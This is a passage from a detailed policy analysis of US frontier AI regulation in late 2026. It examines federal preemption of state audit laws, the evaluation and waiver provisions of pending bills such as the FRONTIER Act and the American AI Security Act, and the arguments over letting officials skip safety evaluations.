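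But the government did that without a licensing law, and it suspended Fable 5 without one too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes heavy regulation but still described the August framework as a "de facto licensing regime" that officials were concocting behind closed doors. The government has therefore blocked models even though evaluation is voluntary, and the main effect of keeping it voluntary has been to let officials decide which models to examine and when.

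The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review period is too short. The companies most willing to submit a model are likely those that already test most carefully.

In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in a statute. Such a law could require written findings and let a company challenge them in court. Political misuse would still be a danger, because after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss whoever ran the review. But an official who wanted to block or approve a model for political reasons would have to contradict a test result on the record.

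## Can Congress cancel the audits that states require?

Congress can cancel state-required audits, because a valid federal statute overrides a state law on the same subject. Some members have repeatedly tried since 2025 to bar states from regulating AI, but no such ban had become law by early December 2026. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires outside audits, and those do not begin until 2028.

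### What Illinois, California and New York require

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor will check whether the company has met its duties under the law and assess its internal controls. Those duties include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and reporting on each new frontier model before deploying it. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), the auditor must be free of financial conflicts of interest, and a company that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

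This audit checks a company's compliance, which is different from testing a model. A developer could pass it in March and release a new model in April that no outsider had examined.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Both states make large developers publish a safety plan and disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing a model, but a developer can lawfully disclose that no outsiders were involved.

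| Law | Outside evaluation required? | Required before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | No |
| California SB 53 | No | No |
| California SB 813 | No, but the state will designate qualified evaluators | No |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No |

California added the last two of its laws in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. But his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also calls the new system voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no developer has to hire an IVO.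 A developer might still want to hire one because a court can take an audit into account if someone sues over harm from a model.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. An early version would have barred them from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, similar to the cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend. The final version, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

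None of these laws makes a model's release wait for an outside evaluation, so an official who wants a quick release does not need a waiver from them. SB 53 does let a developer report safety incidents under a federal reporting standard instead, if California's emergency services office designates that standard as equivalent, but this exception does not cover the safety plan.

### Preemption with and without a replacement

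Congress usually preempts state rules by passing a law that specifies which ones states may no longer enforce. The state law is not repealed, but a company can ignore it and defeat any attempt to enforce it.

Congress does not have to replace a state rule with a federal one. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended most federal control of air fares and barred states from regulating them, so that market competition would set prices. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court treated that law as valid because it gave airlines a right to operate free of state rules. Congress could very probably give AI developers the same right, so that neither the states nor the federal government would require audits.

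### The 2025 moratorium

Congress first seriously attempted this in Section 43201(c) of the original One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the main budget bill of 2025. The clause would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI regulation, including audit requirements, for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, but exempted laws that made AI easier to use. It set no federal safety standard to replace the state and local rules. Hung (2026) asks how such a ban would have affected a local ordinance in Portland.

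The House passed the bill in May 2025. Such budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but their contents must concern the budget, so senators turned the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. Negotiators then tried to shorten the ban to five years. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

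That vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because the compromise had already collapsed and even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn with a rider to the annual defence bill. President Trump backed the idea, but congressional leaders left it out of the final text in December.

If the moratorium had passed in its original form, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed three months after the vote. Illinois would have had little reason to write an audit law.

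### The December 2025 order

On 11 December 2025 the president signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of them. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws, and asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

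The president needed that bill because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, and an order has that force only where a statute supports it. A federal agency cannot preempt state law either unless Congress has given it the power to do so, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986).

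The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution. It will probably argue that a state such as California is in effect regulating the whole country. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A law that applies equally to local and outside companies is hard to overturn on that ground.

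The threat to funding could be more effective, because a state might value the money more than its AI law. But it did not deter New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, or Illinois, whose lawmakers passed SB 315 the following May.

### Federal audits in exchange for state ones

In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed that Congress preempt state frontier AI laws but impose its own audit requirement.

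| Proposal | State laws displaced | Duration | Federal audit in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Most AI regulation | Ten years, later five | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate model development | Three years | Every six months, starting within a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | Every year, starting within a year |

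The June draft would have suspended the Illinois audits for three years. The federal audit duty would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Since the first federal audit was not due until a year after enactment, federal audits would have covered only about two of the three years of preemption. Illinois could probably have enforced its law again once the preemption expired.

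The draft offered much less in place of some other state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that it would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The nearest replacement in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office is a pilot programme to create a template for documenting models.

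The draft drew objections from several groups. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the bill but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", which it said could expose trade secrets. Some companies that want relief from state rules evidently do not want federal audits either. The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should reject the draft as written but pass a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

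Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its preemption clause, section 9, is narrower in subject but has no end date. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate how businesses and individuals use AI. They could also set rules for the AI their own agencies buy, so Illinois could probably still refuse to buy from a developer that had not passed an audit.

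### Where section 9 could leave no audit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace the Illinois audit with a federal one, but the federal audit could start later. The bill sets no delayed starting date for section 9, so preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law. If that happened on 1 July 2027, Illinois could not require the audits due to start in January 2028, and no developer would have to hire a federal auditor until July 2028. Between July 2027 and July 2028, California also could not enforce its requirement that developers publish a safety plan, and the federal version would not yet apply.

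Section 9 also covers more companies than the federal audit does. It would stop states from requiring catastrophic risk audits of any AI developer, whereas the federal audit applies only to frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and earned more than $50 million. Nobody could require such an audit of a company below either threshold. This gap may be small at first, because training a frontier model is expensive. The federal test would even cover a heavily funded company with low sales, which California does not count as large until its yearly revenue passes $500 million.

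The gap could grow, because the bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Each increase would free some developers from the federal audit without giving states back the power to require one. The official would have to explain why those developers no longer posed a catastrophic risk, and a court could review the explanation.

A later Congress could do the same thing more directly. If it repealed the federal audit requirement in a budget rider but left section 9 in place, states would still be unable to require their own audits. Congress could prevent this by making preemption last only as long as the federal requirement does, but the FRONTIER Act does not link the two.

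If a president declined to enforce the bill, state attorneys general could still sue a developer that skipped the federal audit. But if the federal government sued first, states could not sue over the same violation, and if it sued later, the state's case would be paused. A federal administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore file its own case and settle it cheaply.

Section 9 is also unclear about which laws it would displace. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers but doesn't define "new". Illinois could argue that its audit duty is not new, since it was already law when Congress acted. A developer would respond that the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The developer would probably win, because section 9 would do very little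 if it spared all three. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the three laws in the bill's text.

### Would fifty sets of rules conflict?

Companies and the bill's sponsors argue that a developer sells the same model everywhere and should not have to follow different rules in each state. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, praised it for setting uniform standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Obernolte and Trahan add that people's protection should not depend on their zip code.

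For frontier models, the three state laws so far use similar definitions and require similar plans and reports, as the Future of Privacy Forum shows. Where they differ, a company can usually comply with all three by following the strictest. For example, California allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a report within 72 hours meets all three deadlines.

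The Illinois audit also protects people outside Illinois, because it examines the developer's controls rather than a local product. This weakens the zip code argument, but it also means Illinois lawmakers are making policy for people who cannot vote for them.

The case for uniform rules would become much stronger if ten states each required a separate audit with different standards. Duplicate audits cost money and take up the time of the few people qualified to do them. States could reduce the problem by accepting one another's audits, and SB 813 already requires California's agency to avoid duplication where practicable.

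States also point out that Congress has talked about AI safety for years without passing a frontier law, and they argue that they would be giving up existing rules for federal ones that might never work. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, proposed the sensible test that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The 2025 moratorium clearly failed that test. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer on audits and would require more of the largest developers than Illinois does, but it does not fully pass because of gaps in its timing and coverage.

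### The November rewrite

By November 2026 Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

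Under that approach, Illinois could keep its audit if it was at least as strict as the federal one, and other states could go further. Federal law already works this way for much industrial pollution. But companies would lose the uniformity they want, and courts would have to decide which law is stricter. For example, Illinois can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million, while the FRONTIER Act as introduced allows up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. Either penalty could be harsher, depending on how long the violation lasts and how Illinois counts violations.

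The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Trahan would then have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to pass the bill in the House but short of the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate and the majorities needed to override a veto. The president has asked Congress to displace state AI laws, so he may well veto a bill that keeps the strictest ones.

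Supporters of broader preemption may have one more chance to pass it this year, by attaching it to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. In November members of both parties were trying to use that bill to limit chip exports to China, with support from the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House. A preemption rider would be harder to add, because Congress rejected that idea twice in 2025 and many Democrats can expect better terms if they wait until January.

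## What would the pending frontier AI bills let officials skip?

Of the main AI proposals before Congress in early December 2026, only Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would expressly let officials waive rules. Two bills that would require evaluations, the FRONTIER Act and one by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, contain no waiver clause, and reports of the other proposals mention none. But officials could often achieve the same effect as a waiver by missing a deadline or ignoring a warning.

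### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed evaluation rules. Besides the yearly audit for large developers, it would make "very large" developers hire a licensed private evaluator, or IVO. A developer is very large if, over three years, it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

Under the U.S. House text, the IVO would "perform ongoing assessment" of the company's safety plan, its governance and its handling of the risks it finds. The IVO would report at least every six months and also examine models the company uses only internally.

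The assessment would not delay a release. A company could launch a new model the day after receiving a report and wait nearly six months for the next one. A Commerce Department official could order an extra assessment after a major change to a model, but would not have to. The company would have to publish its own assessments of catastrophic risk by launch day. It could withhold these from the public while the model was available only to customers bound to secrecy for security reasons, as long as it sent the assessments to the department.

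The IVO's recommendations would not clearly bind the company either. Within 14 days of a report, the company would have to describe what it has done or plans to do about them, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million a day from a company that skipped these steps. The bill sets no fine for a company that answers on time but leaves the problem unfixed, although the Commerce Department might be able to require some corrections by regulation.

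A company's own safety plan could restrict it more. The bill requires large developers to follow their plans, so a company that had promised not to release models above a certain level of risk would break the law by releasing one. But the company writes the plan, within federal minimum standards. It can change the plan before releasing the model and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change.

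Obernolte says the bill will give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin likes that it applies to only a handful of companies. The most practical criticism came from J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen. He said the sponsors' June draft, which also relied on IVOs, would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to pursue violations. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes him and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who thought not using IVOs at all would be riskier.

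### Licences, thresholds and government work

Companies would not have to hire an IVO until a year after a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, "first licenses an IVO with capacity to accept an engagement". The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence, so delaying the first licence would delay the requirement. Even if the under secretary took the full 180 days and then licensed an IVO immediately, companies would have about 18 months before the requirement applied.

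The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary, and the bill neither requires a Senate vote nor protects the under secretary from dismissal. An evaluator that applied for a licence and got no answer could sue, but the duty would not apply in the meantime. The yearly audits would go ahead because they don't require a licensed evaluator, but they mainly check whether a company follows its own plan.

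The under secretary must also revoke an IVO's licence on certain findings, including that new technology has made its methods obsolete. Methods for testing AI become outdated quickly, so an official who wanted to remove a strict evaluator might well find grounds. The bill does protect evaluators that report problems. An IVO normally loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, but it can keep the licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

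The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If the official raised only the thresholds for very large developers, some companies would drop back to the yearly audit. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a company could eventually train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The official could not bring that model under the law.

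The bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. An IVO could therefore leave out damage a model might do in a lawful military cyber operation. This exclusion is narrower than the EU's exception for military AI, because the IVO would still assess the same model's risks in private hands. How the exclusion applies is less clear if a model escapes its operators' control during a lawful operation, since the developer and the IVO could disagree about whether the risk came from the government's activity or from the model.

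### What happens after a warning

Suppose an IVO concludes that a model already on sale poses an imminent catastrophic risk, perhaps because it could help somebody release a pathogen. The IVO must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours "for consideration of an emergency order". Under section 8, the secretary "may" then suspend or restrict the model. The rules differ greatly depending on what the secretary does next:

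| | The secretary suspends the model | The secretary does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A preliminary basis at first, then a written finding with the facts behind it | None required |
| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding | None |
| Congress | Receives the order within three days | Receives no notice |
| Public | Can read final orders, with redactions | Learns nothing from the department |
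| Hearing | The company can demand one, and the secretary must justify the order | None |
| Courts | A federal court in Washington can set aside an arbitrary final order | Probably cannot intervene |

These rules would still leave the secretary a lot of power to stop a model. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. Even so, the rules would improve on the unpublished letter that suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026.

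Almost nothing would stop a secretary who reads the warning from leaving the model on sale. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts would presume they could not review that decision, and the word "may" in section 8 would do little to overcome that presumption.

The bill makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop the government from using export law for this purpose again, but it would also prevent anyone else from acting on the same ground if the commerce secretary refused. The president could still press the secretary to act, and a later Congress could create another power, as long as the new law referred to section 8.

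The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would need such a reference, for example. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. A second agency with that power could act on a warning that the Commerce Department had ignored.

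The public might not hear about the most urgent warnings. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of the IVO's regular reports. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would file a supplemental report within seven days, but developers would not have to publish it. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the supplemental report, but they could sue a developer only for breaking the law. Selling a model that the secretary has declined to suspend would not in itself be a violation.

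The secretary needs some discretion, because an IVO can be wrong and a false alarm could shut down a service that hospitals rely on. But the secretary would not have to explain to anyone why they disagreed with the IVO.

### The American AI Security Act and default approval

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require a government review of powerful models before release. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Companies would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, according to MeriTalk, so the agency would have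 more power than an IVO would under the FRONTIER Act.

Gottheimer argues that responsible companies will cooperate with the government voluntarily but others will not. His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* says that a purely voluntary system would leave AI as "the Wild West". He also wants to avoid holding up American companies. The bill gives the NSA 30 days for each review, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* says this can be extended once, by 30 days. If the government does not finish in time, the company may deploy the model.

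To see how this default approval could work, suppose the NSA has one team, which needs 40 days to review a model properly and handles one model at a time. It always takes the extension, and it stops work on a model once the company may release it. Three companies submit models ten days apart:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Company A submits its model, and the team starts work. |
| 10 | Company B submits its model, which has to wait. |
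| 20 | Company C submits its model, which also waits. |
| 30 | The NSA extends A's review. |
| 40 | The team finishes A and starts B, whose review the NSA extends. |
| 50 | The NSA extends C's review, which has not begun. |
| 70 | Time runs out for B after 30 days of work. B may release its model, and the team starts C. |
| 80 | Time runs out for C after 10 days of work. C may release its model. |

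The team has finished its review of Company A's model, three-quarters of its review of Company B's and a quarter of its review of Company C's. No official has signed a waiver or approved either unfinished review. With a second team, the NSA would have completed all three reviews, the last on day 80.

The single team could also split its time equally and spend about 27 days on each model. Every review would then finish before its deadline, and the NSA could truthfully report no default approvals, even though no model had received the 40 days it needed.

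An administration that wanted faster releases could give the NSA's reviewers other work. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, since the agency's detailed budget is secret. The review queue could also grow quickly, because the bill requires another review after each substantial modification and developers update their models often. If the review period kept running while the NSA waited for information, a company could benefit from answering slowly.

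Default approval would prevent the NSA from keeping a product off the market indefinitely by never finishing its review. Thirty days may also be plenty for some tests, as AISI's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests.

Both parties have recently supported review deadlines in another field. In early December the House gave final approval to a bill that sets deadlines for federal environmental reviews and limits lawsuits over the projects, with 46 Democrats in favour, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). These deadlines put pressure on the agency to finish, whereas default approval lets a company go ahead when the agency hasn't finished.

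### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part. A developer that broke this rule would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

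The senators want the government to have its own evidence about dangerous models, so that Congress does not have to rely on companies' assurances. Their bill has no default approval, but it requires companies only to take part in the testing programme before releasing a model, not to pass the tests. A company could therefore lawfully release a model that the department had found dangerous.

The energy secretary would have wide control over how demanding the tests were, and one who wanted a model released quickly could have staff run only a few easy tests. The Energy Department has already loosened its own safety rules for new reactors, and its laboratories also develop AI. The programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

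The most serious objection to the bill is that it could make models easier to steal. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and a thief who broke into its systems could then take them. The department's long experience guarding nuclear secrets makes it a better custodian than most agencies, but every extra copy of a model adds some risk.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

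On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week. Cruz, Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it.

The senators were discussing a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof of these precautions and could send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also considering a role for the federal courts when the government wanted to block a model. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

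As reported, both of the secretary's powers were optional. If the secretary asked for no proof and sent no auditors, no evaluation would have been due and no waiver needed. Klobuchar wanted a stronger rule and said developers should have to work with government experts to test their models.

Thune thought Congress could guard against the worst dangers without slowing American companies down. He said of rules for frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). President Trump replied that existing law was enough, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026)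 described it as unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

Anthropic began showing lawmakers its own draft bill in October. The bill would require developers to test their frontier models, publish information about the results and have independent evaluators examine the models periodically. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and companies could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the findings. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

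The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development or use. The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act uses similar thresholds but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

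After the June suspension, Anthropic has an interest in putting a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. A judge would also protect other companies from political punishment. But a judge can rule only if somebody brings a case, so a commerce secretary could ignore an evaluator's warning and leave the model on sale, as under the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

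### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product for a limited time without following every rule. Under the bill, a company that develops or uses AI could apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have a federal regulation waived or modified.

The science office would send the waiver application to the agency responsible for the rule. The company would have to explain the risks to health, safety and consumers and how it planned to reduce them. The agency would normally have 90 days to respond, and if it didn't, the science office could treat that as consent. The director of the science office could also grant a waiver that the agency had refused or restore one that it had withdrawn.

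Suppose a company wants to sell an AI system that adjusts patients' medication, and an FDA rule requires a study that would take a year. The FDA's reviewers might refuse a waiver because they do not yet know how often the system makes dangerous mistakes. The director, a presidential appointee whose office does not regulate medicine, could then overrule them. The waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for a total of up to ten years.

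Cruz argues that many federal rules predate modern AI and block useful products for no good reason, and that American companies need room to experiment to stay ahead of China. He has a point about old rules, since some assume that a person is doing the work. Public Citizen and other critics object that the companies would be experimenting on the public. A temporary trial can be a sensible way to learn whether a rule is still needed, but ten years is a long time for a trial, and the agency that knows the risks best would not make the final decision.

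The SANDBOX Act would not help a developer release a frontier model today, because no federal rule requires an evaluation. It would matter more if Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act. SANDBOX waivers cover agency regulations, not duties set by statute, so a very large developer would still have to hire an IVO. But the company could ask the White House to waive the minimum standards for its safety plan and for the IVO's assessments, because those standards would be Commerce Department regulations.

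### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Can a company release a model first? | Express waiver | Easiest way for officials to avoid a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private IVO | Yes | No | Delay the licences or ignore a warning |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes, if the review runs late | None reported | Leave the reviewers short of staff |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | No, but the model need not pass | No | Run easy tests |
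| Senate draft, September 2026 | Government auditors, if the commerce secretary sends them | Apparently yes | None reported | Send no auditors |
| Anthropic's draft | Private registered evaluators | Apparently yes | None reported | Decline to ask a judge for an order |
| SANDBOX Act | Nobody; it creates no evaluation | Not applicable | Yes | Grant the waiver |

The other pending bills will lapse in January along with the FRONTIER Act. In the new Congress, Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto will take about 11 Republican votes in the Senate and 31 in the House.

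The FRONTIER Act has the best chance of passing the House, because Trahan will be in the majority and is already rewriting it. In November more than two dozen House members formed a cross-party caucus on AI safety that plans to help write bills, according to Lau and colleagues. Competition between committees could slow the bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

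Gottheimer's bill may attract more Republicans because it deals only with national security, which he wants the next Congress to tackle early. The NSA review is also easier to explain to voters than a system of licensed evaluators. But companies that fought a 90-day voluntary review in the spring are unlikely to welcome a compulsory one that can last 60 days.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has a sponsor in each party, but it also has the strictest rule on release, so it would probably struggle to reach 60 votes in the Senate. The Senate talks could resume, though Thune will no longer set the chamber's agenda and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Anthropic's draft is more likely to supply clauses for another bill than to pass on its own, and the senators were already considering a role for the courts a month before the draft became public.

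The SANDBOX Act is the least likely to pass, because it depends on Democrats giving a Trump appointee the power to overrule regulators. Cruz could still offer to support a safety bill in exchange for a narrower version of his waivers.

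## When is skipping an evaluation justified, and which safeguards keep it in check?

Cruz may never get his waivers, but serious people defend the idea behind them, that an elected official should be able to lift a safety requirement when waiting for the evaluation result would do more harm than releasing the product.

### The case for an override power

A slow review can lead to deaths for which the reviewer may never be blamed. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), argues that this gives the FDA a reason to be too cautious. Newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug it approves, but the people who die because it holds back a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard", since nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved. An AI evaluator would have the same incentive. The public would hear about it if criminals attacked a hospital with a model the evaluator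 had cleared, but nobody would know to blame the evaluator for delaying a model that could have found the hospital's security flaws first.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a much larger claim. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks AI that far exceeds human ability could cure disease and reverse ageing. If a successful launch raised people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, then even a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone would raise the expected average, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42.

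That calculation compares launching now with never launching, but an evaluation takes weeks. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he often favours building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which is when a pre-release evaluation would happen. At the death rate he uses, about 5 million people, or 0.06% of the world's population, die in 30 days. Even if AI could have saved all of them, a month of testing would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 0.06 percentage points. But Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

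Military officials worry about losing time to an enemy. Under the Pentagon's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), staff must weigh risks "as if we were at war" and measure how fast they deploy AI. Hegseth has said his department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He has a point, because soldiers can die for lack of a new defence as well as from a faulty one. But the argument assumes that the new system works. Under a separate 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, military AI is expected to be reliable and controllable, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, and confirming that it is requires testing.

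Elected officials can also claim a right to make decisions about risk, which evaluators lack. According to Civil Service World, a magazine for British officials, only a minister has the democratic mandate to take risks with public money. Durrant (2021), in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, gives the example of the 2008 financial crisis, when the chancellor, Alistair Darling, told Treasury officials to guarantee British savings in Icelandic banks, although the Treasury did not consider this the best use of public money. Durrant thinks Darling was right politically. Similarly, an AI evaluator can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but has no special authority to say how much of that risk a country should accept in return for faster medical research.

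### How strict should approval be?

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) quantitatively assesses the complaint that reviewers are too cautious. Based on a trial's results, the FDA may mistakenly approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. Researchers normally design trials so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. Isakov and colleagues instead looked for the threshold that would minimise the total expected harm to patients from both mistakes.

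In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) assumed an even chance that a new drug works. They scored each disease's severity from 0 to 1, using American data on deaths and disability, and gave the side effects of medical treatment a score of 0.07. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, so rejecting a drug that worked would do a patient about ten times as much harm as approving one that didn't. Prostate cancer scored only 0.05. They also counted the harm to people who take a bad drug during the trial and to everyone who waits for a good one.

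For pancreatic cancer, Isakov and colleagues put the best threshold between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, they put it between 1.2% and 1.5%, which makes the usual threshold too lenient. In the 2015 version, the usual threshold was too strict for 20 of 25 deadly diseases and too lenient for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer.

These results mostly support Tabarrok, but they support changing the standard more than letting an official override it. A regulator could set a looser threshold for pancreatic cancer in advance and apply it to every company. The FDA has not moved far toward this approach. Its guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence, still lists matching the conventional error rate as the first way to design one, according to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

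The method is hard to apply to AI. Health statisticians know roughly how many people pancreatic cancer kills, but nobody has comparable figures for attacks that use AI models. A dangerous model could also harm people who have never used it, whereas a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it.

### The case against

Politicians have their own reasons to misjudge risk. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A safety evaluation is a form of preparation, and voters don't see the harm it prevents. A president who speeds up a launch can take credit this year and may leave the consequences to a successor.

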